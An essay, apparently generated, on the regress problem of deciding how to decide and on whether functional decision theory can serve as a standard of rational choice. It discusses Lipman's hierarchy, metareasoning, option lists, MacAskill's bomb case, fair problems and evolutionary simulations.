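Smith (1991) asks, in the subtitle of *Deciding How to Decide*, whether there is a regress problem at all. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, notes that people do stop at some finite point and asks what makes stopping there rational. An agent could be able to stop without having a good reason to, so whether it can stop is a separate problem from whether stopping is rational.

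### Choices and fixed steps

Premise 1 is true by the definition of a top-level procedure. Premise 2 is much weaker than it looks, because something has to fix the list of acts and the time limit, but the agent doesn't have to choose them. A pocket calculator adds from the right-hand column without deciding to start there. Similarly, a program that compares twelve listed acts in a set order and stops after one second doesn't choose the list or the limit, because both are part of its procedure. The program acts after one second, so the conclusion is false of it.

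One second may still be a poor limit, and Lin's question about rationality remains. The reply also changes the top-level procedure, which now consists of FDT's equation, a list, a model and a limit. Two machines with the same equation but different limits therefore run different top-level procedures and may act differently on the same evidence.

One could also deny that the agent has to calculate anything. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, argues that real people don't consciously compute expected utilities for every choice, and that there is no reason to think they should. A decision theory can then describe which option fits an agent's beliefs and desires, however the agent reaches its choice. This avoids the regress, but FDT would no longer be the algorithm that produces the agent's choices.

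Simple rules of thumb may not avoid the regress either. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that weighing whether further thinking is worth the time and effort leads to a regress, and they recommend quick heuristics instead. Feeney (2001) replies in *Simple heuristics* that in some cases these heuristics also lead to an endless series of decisions about how to decide. A built-in heuristic ends the series, but an agent with several heuristics needs a way to choose one.

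Premise 3 fails for another reason. A designer who wants the machine to judge how long to think can list "think more" alongside the ordinary acts, and the machine can compare them all at once.

### Lipman's hierarchy

The statistician Leonard Savage worried in 1967 that expected utility theory is too demanding. Someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The economist Barton Lipman takes up this problem in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). He imagines an agent that can take either $100 or f(1) dollars, where f(1) is 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 if it isn't. The agent can read the definition of f without knowing the value of f(1).

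Lipman treats uncertainty about the unknown value as uncertainty about the state of the world. One of the states is logically impossible, but the agent can't yet tell which. Computing means ruling out impossible states. An FDT agent also reasons about impossibilities, but may have to do so even when it knows they are impossible.

Besides taking one of the two payments, the agent in the example can try to compute f(1) or first buy a book of algorithms. It may be unsure how well these methods work and how much time or money they take, so a model in which it simply picks the best method assumes the kind of perfect rationality that the model was meant to do without. Adding methods for choosing among these methods raises the same problem, because the agent may be unsure about those too.

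Lipman asks whether one can ever arrive at a complete set of options O, for which

O = D(U(O))

U(O) is the agent's uncertainty about the options in O, and D gives every way of acting or of first reducing that uncertainty. If O satisfies this equation, another level adds no new options.

Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on is generally not enough. A procedure might begin with a computation from level 1, continue with one that first appears at level 2, then one that first appears at level 3, and so on without end. Such a procedure belongs to no finite level, but it becomes available once all the finite levels are in place. Lipman therefore extends the series beyond the finite levels and proves that a long enough series always reaches a complete set. The proof requires a cap, which may be infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can learn about from a single computation.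 Without the cap, there would always be more computations than the model's uncertainty could cover.

The economist builds this hierarchy to describe the agent, who never works through it. The agent takes the option that looks best to it, and its options include every available way of thinking further. So an agent of limited rationality can make all its choices by one rule without inconsistency.

But the result doesn't help anyone build such an agent. Lipman proves that a complete set exists without showing how to construct it, and he takes the agent's first impressions of its options as given. His model also ignores the computation a machine would need to search its options for the best one. He points out that the order of the options can matter. An agent with 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the second is always better than the first, but may miss this if the better one is 20,000th.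 And no procedure in the model can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so the agent always acts with some doubt about how it decides.

### When more thinking is worth its cost

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a rule for what they call *metareasoning*, a machine's reasoning about its own reasoning. Under this rule, a computation is worth doing if its expected gain outweighs the time and other resources it uses.

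To put numbers on Lipman's example, suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to the number not being prime. Without further thought, f(1) is worth 0.4 × $200, or $80, so the agent takes the $100. If it first tests the number, it can take $200 when the number isn't prime and $100 when it is, which is worth 0.4 × $200 + 0.6 × $100, or $140. The test adds $40, so the agent should run it if it costs less than that.

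Now suppose the agent doesn't know whether the test costs $10 or $90, and thinks the two equally likely. The expected cost is $50, so the agent should skip the test. But a manual might list the price. If it lists $10, the agent runs the test and expects to end up with $130. If it lists $90, the agent takes the $100. The average is $115, so the manual is worth up to $15.

The agent may also be unsure of the manual's price, but the possible gains shrink with each further level of checking. If every test or manual costs at least $1, learning a step's price can't be worth more than the step's net gain at that minimum price. The most the agent can gain therefore falls by at least $1 at each level and reaches zero after 40 levels. Stopping the agent immediately costs it at most $40, so a designer with some idea of the stakes can set a reasonable limit without solving the whole hierarchy.

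Applying the rule requires working out the value of a test, which takes time. Working out whether that calculation is worthwhile also takes time, so at some level the machine has to calculate without first deciding whether to.

FDT adds a complication because thinking can leave an FDT agent worse off, even apart from the time it takes. In the mugging with a distant digit of π, an agent that follows the 2026 operational form of FDT refuses to pay if it has computed the digit and found it even, but pays if it hasn't computed it. By the agent's beliefs before the calculation, not computing the digit is worth $4,950, while computing it is worth nothing because Omega foresees the refusal. The agent should therefore give up as much as $4,950 to avoid a free calculation. A stopping rule that counts only the time and resources used by thinking would make the agent compute the digit and lose the expected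 $4,950.

### What belongs on the list of acts

FDT's equation takes the set of acts, A, as given, and adding one act can change the result. If an FDT agent meets Death in Damascus and can only stay or flee, it stays and dies, since Death will find it in either city and fleeing costs $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a truly random coin, which gives the agent a 50% chance of survival because Death can't predict how it will land. If the coin is free and the agent flees only on tails, tossing it is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000, or $499,500, while staying is worth $0. The two versions differ only in whether A includes the coin toss, since the equation, the beliefs about Death and the utilities are the same in both.

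It also matters how the list describes the acts. Suppose you find a bush whose berries may be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries, and they are in fact blueberries. You can eat a blueberry, but Schwarz argues that "eat a blueberry" is not a suitable option. If you suppose that you eat a blueberry, you already assume that the berry is safe, so the calculation ignores the risk of poisoning even if you are nearly sure that the berry is poisonous. He shows that this problem affects both EDT and CDT. FDT would have the same problem if its function could return "eat a blueberry".

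Schwarz suggests some conditions for a good list of options. It should include only options the agent can bring about, or the theory may advise a hiker at a junction to fly. It should also cover every act the agent can perform, including both the left and right turns. And no option should entail another, so "raise a hand" shouldn't appear beside "raise your left hand".

These conditions are hard to meet if an option must also reveal nothing the agent is unsure of. A marksman controls his posture so finely that he is in effect choosing among thousands of joint positions. Descriptions that distinguish them all must be very specific, but he couldn't say with certainty which position he is about to take. Describing the options as intentions doesn't help much, because "I intend to hit the target" fits thousands of positions equally well.

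Schwarz's solution is to give each possible command from the agent's decision system an arbitrary label that carries no information about the world. The agent learns from experience what usually follows each command. A robot might find that command L moves it left 80% of the time, then lower its estimate to 50% on learning that the floor is slippery. It can be certain that it has chosen L without being certain that it will move.

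Treating options as command labels fits FDT well, since a function's output can be any label. A simple robot may have the same commands available in every situation, so its wiring fixes the list of options and ends the regress of deciding which options to consider. However, the labels don't determine what a twin running the same function will do. If someone has wired the twin in reverse, the command L moves one robot left and the other right, and the dependence graph has to show this.

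Most things people decide to do would also take a robot many commands. With ten possible commands and a plan of twenty steps, a robot has 10²⁰ sequences to compare. A designer can add commands for whole plans, or a rule that searches only some of the sequences, but either one determines which plans the robot considers. Schwarz accepts that people who draw up decision tables leave out most of what an agent could do. For example, someone at a junction could also sit down and try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Leaving out such options rarely changes the recommendation, but knowing when it would takes judgment.

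### Choosing a function to copy

An agent could try to settle all these matters at once by choosing a complete decision function. FDT′, a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares reject, doesn't achieve this. It tries each function on a list and copies the best, but the function that carries out the search, d, isn't on the list, and the agent never chooses it.

Newcomb's predictor forecasts d, so the agent still has to suppose, impossibly, that d behaves like each function on the list. Adding d to the list wouldn't help, because the agent can't tell how well d does without knowing which function d selects, which the search is supposed to determine.

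In 2026, another reading of FDT made it look almost trivial. It treats the environment as a program, Env, that takes a policy as input and returns a utility. FDT then becomes

Policy* = argmax over policies of Env(Policy)

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the environment program runs the policy twice, once for the agent and once for the twin. With payoffs of 10 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection, the search returns "cooperate" without using a graph or a "do" operator. CDT corresponds to an environment in which something the predictor couldn't foresee, such as a cosmic ray, can overwrite the agent's move after the predictor has run the policy.

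The notation makes dependence easier to see, but a programmer still has to specify it. The twin cooperates because the programmer wrote its move as a second call to the agent's policy, which represents the same dependence as the arrow in FDT's graph. If she had written the twin as a separate program, with different code that happens to give the same answers, changing the policy would not change the twin's move, and the search would return "defect".

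The search also takes place outside the environment it evaluates. The predictor in the program runs the policy being evaluated, not the search. If the agent runs the search itself, a real predictor has to forecast the search, which is the function d in FDT′. The formula gives the right answer because it replaces d with each policy everywhere at once, which is the impossible supposition Yudkowsky and Soares described. For a designer who hasn't yet installed anything, this supposition is ordinary, because the agent could run any of the policies.

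The proposal leaves building Env and searching through policies to other work. There may be infinitely many policies, some environments are uncomputable, and two agents that simulate each other may never finish.

### The designer's question

Some defenders of FDT think the designer's position is the right one. On their view, decision theory is about what source code an agent should run, rather than what it should choose in the moment. One of them describes FDT as what you get when CDT selects the code for an agent that is about to face predictors.

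A programmer who follows CDT and writes the code before the predictor examines it will make her agent one-box in Newcomb's problem, as FDT recommends, because her choice of code causes the forecast. But she will make it defect against a twin that evolved independently on the other side of the universe, because nothing she writes affects that twin. FDT is supposed to recommend cooperation in that case, so choosing code by CDT gives a different theory from FDT.

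Other defenders reject the designer's question because an FDT agent doesn't choose its code. It works out what its fixed code will return. Suppose someone unexpectedly offers you $1,000,000 if the state of the world a minute ago logically implied that you would raise your hand now. Someone else will pay you $1,000 to keep your hand still. You can't go back and install different code. An FDT agent raises its hand, because when it considers raising its hand, it supposes that the earlier state of the world implied that it would. A CDT agent keeps its hand still, unless something changed its code more than a minute ago.

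A designer also needs to know who her agent will meet. An agent that pays for a rescue from the desert does well among honest drivers, but it attracts drivers who strand travellers to charge them. The designer has to estimate how common each kind of driver is before she can say which code is best, so she still needs a probability distribution P to answer the question "What code should it run?"

A theory of decisions ranks the acts available at a given moment, a theory of policies ranks plans for responding to every observation, and a theory of agents ranks complete programs, including how they think. Ranking policies matters when others forecast what the agent would do in situations that may never arise. The rankings of programs and policies can differ when payoffs depend on how an agent reaches its choice. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a predictor who rewards only agents that choose the alphabetically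 first act because it comes first. A designer who expected the agent to face only this predictor should install that rule, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider such problems unfair and don't count them against FDT.

A theory of agents should also account for the computing resources they use. Two programs can have exactly the same policy while one uses a thousand times as much electricity. FDT's published equation and its policy version rank a function's outputs, not the programs that could compute them. Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT for fair problems, and a choice between a fast program and a slow one with the same outputs is not a fair problem. Even if FDT succeeded completely on fair problems, a designer still wouldn't know from that how long her machine should compute.

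### Uncertainty about which theory is right

An agent might also doubt that FDT is correct. In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, MacAskill (2016) develops *metanormativism*, the view that decision theory should take such doubts into account. He motivates the view only briefly and concentrates on its consequences. One is that it makes sense of intuitions that seem to conflict. Many people would smoke in the smoking lesion problem, as CDT recommends, but wouldn't press a button that kills all psychopaths if they thought only a psychopath would press it, although CDT may recommend pressing. He also argues that the view favours CDT over EDT.

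The simplest way to act on such doubts is to weight each theory's valuation by one's confidence in it. Suppose an agent with 99% confidence in FDT, 0.5% in CDT and 0.5% in EDT receives the letter about termites. Under EDT, paying is worth $999,000 more than refusing. Under CDT and FDT, refusing is worth more, but by at most $1,000. The weighted advantage of paying is 0.005 × $999,000, or $4,995, and that of refusing is at most 0.995 × $1,000, or $995. So the agent pays, despite its 99.5% confidence in theories under which refusing is better.

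The weighting rule has overridden FDT here, so FDT is no longer the top-level procedure, just as it isn't in pragmatic FDT, which falls back to CDT. One could prevent this by scaling the valuations so that no theory counts for more merely because it assigns higher stakes. But the valuations can be scaled in different ways, and the agent's choice would depend on which one its designer picked.

The agent could then doubt the weighting rule as well. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine calls this the "Guidance Regress Problem". If a friend gives you a rule for handling your uncertainty, and then another for handling your uncertainty about the first, the two rules may conflict. In *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, Trammell (2021) says such doubts can leave a person forever uncertain what to do and, as the title indicates, looks for a fixed point.

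An agent that is unsure which rule to use at every level can still arrive at a single value for an act. Suppose two theories value an act at 0 and 100. One rule for combining them weights them equally and gives 50. Another puts 70% of the weight on the higher value and gives 70. Applying the same two rules to these results gives 60 and 64. The gap shrinks from 100 to 20 to 4, and with further levels both values approach 62.5. The agent can act on that figure without being sure which rule is right. This depends on every rule being some kind of average. A rule such as "follow the theory you find most likely" may not bring the values closer.

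Some philosophers conclude from the regress that at least one norm must apply to agents whatever they believe about it. A machine's outermost rule is similar, since it operates whether or not the machine believes in it. An FDT machine could assign only a 10% probability to "FDT is the correct decision theory" and still take the action the equation returns. That probability doesn't affect the result unless the machine's utility function depends on whether FDT is correct. Its uncertainty about boxes, predictors and graphs can affect the result, because it enters the calculation of expected utility.

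### What a fixed rule leaves to the designer

An outermost rule that the machine does not choose can end every series described above. It can fix the commands to compare, the order in which to compare them, how to break a tie and when to act. The machine then never has to decide how to decide, because someone has already made those decisions for it. *Second-Order Decisions* (2023) classifies strategies for simplifying choices by who bears the burden of deciding and when. Following a rule can take a lot of work to prepare for and little at the moment of choice, while delegating can pass the work to somebody else. A designer who writes a complete stopping rule for a machine takes on the work of preparation, which includes foreseeing the situations in which the machine will use the rule.

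An FDT machine's choice can depend on how much computing time its designer allows. Suppose two machines have the same beliefs and use FDT's equation, and each can take either $100 or f(1), which is $200 if a certain number isn't prime. The first doesn't have enough time to test the number, so it takes the $100, while the second runs a quick test, finds that the number isn't prime, and takes the $200. The equation doesn't specify a time limit, so the choice is underspecified until the designer sets one.

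She could also let the machine change its own limit. If "extend the limit by a minute" is one of the acts the machine compares using FDT's equation, it still chooses by FDT, under whatever limit is then in force. If a separate monitor lengthens or shortens the limit based on the acts that result, the monitor is tuning FDT, and the top-level procedure consists of both. Even in the first design, the machine needs an initial limit, and it can't use the equation to choose that one.

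## Whether FDT can be the standard of rational choice

Once a designer has fixed the beliefs, the graph, the list of acts, the rule for ties and the time limit, FDT's equation returns one act, and a machine with FDT as its top-level procedure will perform it. That act could still be bad. Critics of FDT describe cases in which all these inputs are fixed and the equation returns an act that they think no rational agent would perform.

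### The bomb

MacAskill gives the best-known case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box it would choose. She put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and nothing there otherwise. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

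FDT recommends Left. MacAskill puts no price on the agent's life, so let D be the loss from burning to death, in dollars. If the agent's function returns "Left" on seeing the bomb, the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and planted nothing, so the agent takes an empty box for free. It dies only if she made a mistake. If the function returns "Right", the agent almost certainly pays the fee. The expected losses are

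Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D

Right: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100

The agent therefore takes Left unless D is more than about $10²⁶. If it values its life at $1,000,000, as in the other examples, the expected loss from Left is a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar. People accept far greater risks of death to save $100, for instance by driving to a cheaper shop. But few would take Left after seeing the bomb. CDT and EDT agents take Right, because both start from the fact that the bomb is there.

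MacAskill's bomb case counts against FDT only if the simulation also saw a bomb. A commenter on his critique pointed out that he doesn't specify this. If the simulation saw an empty left box, the forecast depended on what the agent does when it sees an empty box, which is to take Left. What it does when it sees a bomb then affects only whether it burns, so an FDT agent takes Right, as other agents would.

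Some defenders of FDT add that if the simulation did see a bomb, the agent can't rule out that it *is* the simulation, in which case taking Left saves the real agent $100. This reply supports Left only for agents that already expected to take it. On seeing a bomb, such an agent should be almost certain that it is the simulation, because a real agent of that kind almost never sees one. An agent that expects to take Right should think it about equally likely that it is the simulation or the real agent, and an even chance of burning to death is a good reason not to take Left.

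### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill thinks the case shows that FDT violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what situation it is in and how much utility each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. Expected utility is a method for handling uncertainty, and such an agent has none. One might object that a careful reasoner is never certain of anything empirical. He answers that an agent is certain of whatever it counts as evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would serve the same purpose.

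Guaranteed Payoffs forbids taking the bomb, but it also forbids Parfit's hitchhiker from paying the driver. Once in the city, the hitchhiker is certain that they are safe and that paying costs $1,000. Yet many people think the hitchhiker should pay. Anyone who would pay the driver but take the right-hand box needs some other principle to distinguish the cases.

One possible difference is that the hitchhiker has already gained from being an agent that pays, whereas the agent facing the bomb has gained nothing from being an agent that takes Left. Another critic's example casts doubt on this explanation too. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes you only if she forecasts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no further benefit. You have now been awake for thirty years. If waking life is worth L to you and keeping the leg is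 worth c, being an agent that cuts is worth 0.999 × (L − c) and being one that doesn't is worth 0.001 × L. FDT therefore recommends cutting whenever c is less than about 99.9% of L. You have already gained from being an agent that cuts, but many people who would pay the driver would keep the leg.

Schwarz makes the same objection with lower stakes. A blackmailer threatens to expose an indiscretion, which would ruin you, unless you make a single payment of $1. She predicts very reliably, though not infallibly, who will pay, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because agents who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgment from premises that the other accepts.

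### Doing better on average

In a comment on the critique, Demski defends taking Left by arguing that nobody should pose a decision problem without having in mind a procedure that would reliably put agents into it. He calls this procedure the *construction*, and he would judge agents by how well they cope with it as a whole. The construction for the bomb case has to include the prediction. If 10²⁴ agents disposed to take Left go through it, about one of them faces the scene MacAskill describes and burns, while the rest save $100 each.

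Yudkowsky and Soares offer several reasons to one-box when both boxes are transparent. Agents would commit to one-boxing if they had advance notice, and an EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold so that it couldn't see the million. They write that these reasons have force because agents who one-box end up with more utility, which is a version of the main argument for FDT.

Whether they do depends on which agents one compares. The table gives the winnings of FDT and CDT agents in the transparent problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

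| | FDT agents | CDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| Winnings on seeing a full box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Winnings on seeing an empty box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Share who see a full box | 99% | 1% |
| Average winnings | $990,010 | $11,000 |

Among agents who see the same thing, CDT agents never do worse than FDT agents and sometimes do $1,000 better. Averaged over all agents, CDT agents do $979,010 worse, because so few of them see a full box. Both comparisons are correct, and they differ because an agent's theory affects which situation it faces as well as how it acts there.

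Schwarz defends comparing agents within a given situation. A reader of his post objected that the situations in which CDT agents do better are impossible if the predictor is perfect, and rare if she is merely good. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind, and granted that selfish FDT agents often do better as a population. But he thinks the better test is which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, though he admits he can't prove this.

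Schwarz intends his Procreation case to remove even FDT's average advantage. In it, a man's father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommends having children, each generation of FDT agents has a miserable life, while CDT agents in the same position stay childless and do better. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which the FDT agents win. But as an earlier section explained, this argument depends on treating father and son as facing a single input.

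MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle on one measure of how well a decision theory does. In different passages they compare what agents get by following a theory, what they would get on average from facing a dilemma repeatedly, and what they can expect before a dilemma begins. They also argue that anybody would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in. If people there burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed any other theory. If he knew what was in the boxes and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT.

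Demski's measure is more exact. He writes that an updateless agent does best in the sense that its policy has the highest expected value according to its own prior. But we can't use this to choose between the theories, because each does best by its own measure. A CDT agent's act has the highest expected value if we calculate that value causally, and an EDT agent's act does if we use conditional probabilities.

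### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares write that "no one decision theory outperforms all others in all settings". For example, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone she expects to two-box in Newcomb's problem, and FDT agents would get nothing from her. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT appears to do at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. On this view, Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to whether an agent one-boxes, whatever its reasons.

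Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is hard to make precise. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, whereas agents who follow CDT or EDT may win. The rule doesn't mention FDT, and each player's payoff depends only on what she does, so the game seems to satisfy the definition. Yet it is plainly rigged against Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare how she does in this game with how the CDT agent does in the game "act differently from the CDT agent". But they don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether there always is one.

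The claim about fair problems would be empty if Fiona's game were excluded because she can't win it. The restriction to fair problems has to be based on a feature that one can check without knowing which theory does well.

Schwarz doubts that there is such a feature, because "depends on" has the same ambiguity as the theories. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better. Defenders of CDT can insist that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the outcome depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT. His objection shows that someone who hasn't already accepted FDT's kind of dependence has no reason to accept its list of fair problems, though it doesn't show that this kind of dependence is the wrong one.

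### A simulated population

One might try to settle the matter by experiment. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated populations of FDT and CDT agents. In each generation, the agents played about 100 rounds of a game. The program then copied 1% of them, favouring high earners, removed 1%, favouring low earners, and changed the type of a further 0.1% at random.

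In a prisoner's dilemma, players each got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected, while a lone defector got 10 and a lone cooperator 1. The population of ten thousand agents began as one third defectors, representing CDT agents, one third unconditional cooperators, and one third FDT agents. Before each game, a player received a signal of the opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents calculated that they should cooperate on the signal "FDT" and defect otherwise. In the first generation, their expected score was 6.8 per game, against 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they went on to take over the population.

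The result depended on the signal's accuracy. At 60% or less, FDT agents never found it worthwhile to cooperate, so they behaved exactly like defectors and spread at the same rate. Their advantage appeared at about 65%. When defectors started as about 90% of the population, FDT agents still eventually won, but only because random changes of type kept adding to their numbers until they met each other often enough. Without those changes, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

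FDT agents also took over in the problem with transparent boxes, where the full box held 10,000, the sure reward was 1,000 and the predictor was right 99% of the time. They could expect 9,910 per round, against 1,100 for CDT agents. When Topper drew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated in three runs out of six. In the other three, the predictor was presumably too inaccurate for one-boxing to have the higher expected reward, so both types took both boxes.

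In the remaining game, players tried to guess two thirds of the average guess, and some players guessed at random. In the first round the FDT agents guessed 21.05, exactly the expected target, while the CDT agents guessed 23.68. The population settled at about 78% FDT agents. But in the program, the CDT agents could not predict one another and left each other out of their estimates. Topper concedes that this is a rather shallow picture of how CDT agents would reason.

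Topper wanted to settle the dispute over one-boxing empirically, not philosophically. But a program that copies high earners uses the average over whole populations, which is the measure Schwarz rejects. Defenders of CDT already grant that one-boxers leave richer, so the simulation confirms something both sides believe. Moreover, the signal in the prisoner's dilemma identified an agent's type and not its act, so FDT agents would have defected against a CDT agent even if it had cooperated. It isn't obvious that this game is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's own standard.

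The choice of competitors also limits the result. Topper left EDT out as unpopular, although EDT agents would also cooperate with their twins, and every CDT agent was selfish. Schwarz points out that a designer can get much of FDT's success by changing what an agent wants. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will compare the total years, so silence is never worse than confessing and is better if the twin is silent. Likewise, blackmailers will avoid a CDT agent so proud that it would rather be ruined than pay. Such agents would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks situations like that practically never arise in a world like ours.

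### Acts, dispositions and algorithms

Once the hitchhiker is in the city, one can ask whether it should pay, whether it is better off for being the sort of agent that pays, and what program an engineer should have given it. The first question is about an act, the second about a disposition and the third about an algorithm, and the answers can differ within a single theory.

| | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
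| Act: should it pay now? | No, since paying gains it nothing | Yes |
| Disposition: is it good to be an agent that pays? | Yes, if it can become one before the driver judges it | Yes, for the same reason that it should pay |
| Algorithm: what should an engineer install? | Whatever program would cause the best results, given the drivers it is likely to meet | The equation ranks outputs, not programs |

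MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate the standard for right acts with the method for choosing them. He contrasts the standard for winning at chess, checkmate, with rules of thumb that help someone win, such as keeping the queen back early on. A theory can state a standard for right acts without being a good method for choosing them, and he takes CDT and EDT to be such standards. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which agents end up with the most utility, and he thinks it odd to present an answer to that question as a rival to CDT. Their comparison is less odd if the equations for CDT, EDT and FDT are all read as algorithms, but then it doesn't settle which acts are rational.

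As an alternative, he proposes *Global CDT*, which uses CDT to evaluate acts, characters, rules and anything else. Its defenders can say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma but that it is still best to be a person who cooperates, because others can often tell what a person is like and treat her accordingly. He doesn't think this makes the same thing both rational and irrational, because cooperating is an irrational act produced by a rational disposition.

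Global CDT, like choosing an agent's code by CDT, gives no reason to cooperate with a twin on the far side of the universe. It is also awkward as advice, because an agent with a firm disposition to pay does pay, and so can't satisfy both the theory's verdict on the disposition and its verdict on the act. Yudkowsky and Soares find this kind of conflict unacceptable. They reserve "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory of action endorses, and argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to behave as though one had done so.

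If an engineer who accepts the split calculates by CDT that an FDT machine would earn the most, she can install FDT and still judge each of the machine's acts by CDT. If the machine refused a blackmailer who had targeted it by mistake, she would think that it had acted irrationally and that she had been right to build it.

### FDT as a theory of commitment

In July 2026, a proposal recast FDT as a theory of commitment. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent should bind itself to refuse blackmail if it can do so before the blackmailer makes her forecast. But blackmail is only one of many situations in which an earlier commitment would have helped, and an agent can't foresee them all. It could instead make a single commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. From then on it would act much as FDT recommends, without believing that its choices affect the past.

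On this reading, the agent facing the bomb has already committed itself to taking Left. When it made that commitment, the policy would almost certainly save it $100, with a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning. It has been extraordinarily unlucky, and it takes Left out of loyalty to its earlier self, as someone might keep a ruinous promise. On this proposal, the act isn't rational in the usual sense. Decision theory covers which choices are rational, and commitment theory covers how an agent should make its future self choose irrationally.

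This explains why a sensible agent might take Left, but only if it made the commitment in time. In MacAskill's story, the predictor ran her simulation long ago. If the agent commits after that, the commitment has no effect on whether there is a bomb, and a CDT agent has no reason to make it. The proposal's answer is that hardly anyone has been modelled closely enough before committing for this to matter. That may be true of people, but a programmer can give a predictor a copy of a machine on the day she finishes it. FDT doesn't depend on when the agent commits, since an FDT agent refuses the blackmailer whether or not it has made a commitment.

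A person may also be psychologically unable to keep such a commitment in front of a live bomb. A machine would have no trouble keeping it if the commitment were its outermost rule. But then the commitment would be the machine's top-level procedure. Like FDT, it would need a prior from which to judge which commitments would have been good to make, and an account of what would have changed if the machine had made them.

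### Predictors as players

Another defence, also from July 2026, accepts that the agent in the bad situation loses, but denies that this is strange. A predictor who responds to what an agent *would* do in a situation that may never arise is in effect another player in a game. In the ultimatum game, for instance, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. Responders who reject insulting offers lose money each time, but proposers who expect this offer them more.

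The defence turns the bomb case into a game by giving the predictor a motive. An extortionist can lock up a company's data or leave it alone. If she locks it up, the company can pay $100 to recover it (like taking Right) or refuse and suffer a huge loss (like taking Left with the bomb there). She loses something by attacking a company that refuses, so she attacks only those she expects to pay. She almost never attacks a company known to refuse, but once in a trillion trillion times she misjudges one and it suffers the loss. Nobody finds it puzzling that a good policy in a game sometimes loses.

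The critics can accept all of this and still deny that refusing is rational once the attack has come. Game theory doesn't settle the question in FDT's favour. Its standard test for a plan, subgame perfection, requires every part of the plan to be in the player's interest when the time comes to carry it out, including the parts the player expects never to use. A threat that would hurt the player who carries it out fails this test. Topper, who favours FDT, notes that one-boxing with transparent boxes and paying the hitchhiker's driver would normally count as failing it. Even on the defence's own account, the meaning of "rational" doesn't settle whether to judge the branch or the policy, and the dispute is an old one about honouring commitments that no longer benefit the agent.

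The comparison also adds incentives that the original case leaves out, since the extortionist has a reason to spare companies that refuse and a company has a reputation to protect. MacAskill's predictor is dead, her motives are unknown, and no one is left to form an opinion of the agent. He included these details to remove the ordinary reasons for carrying out a threat that harms the person who makes it.

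### A bet that CDT agents accept

CDT agents do well in the bomb case, but predictors can exploit them too. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. A buyer may take at most one. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would *not* take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

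The seller can't have predicted that the buyer would take both boxes, so at least one of them contains $3. A CDT agent treats the contents as independent of its choice. Its probabilities that each box is full must add up to at least 1, so it gives at least one box a probability of one half or more. It expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box, and buys it. But whichever box it buys, the seller predicted the purchase with probability 75%. The box is therefore full only 25% of the time, and the agent loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average.

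Oesterheld and Conitzer extend this to a sure loss. In their version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she asks for $0.20 to cancel the offer. A CDT agent knows that it would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays. It therefore loses $0.20 for sure, although it could have lost nothing by paying nothing on Monday and buying nothing on Tuesday.

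Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar failure in the Death in Damascus problem. A CDT agent always thinks that one of the cities offers at least an even chance of survival. It declines to pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death can't predict, because it thinks it can do as well for free, and it dies with certainty.

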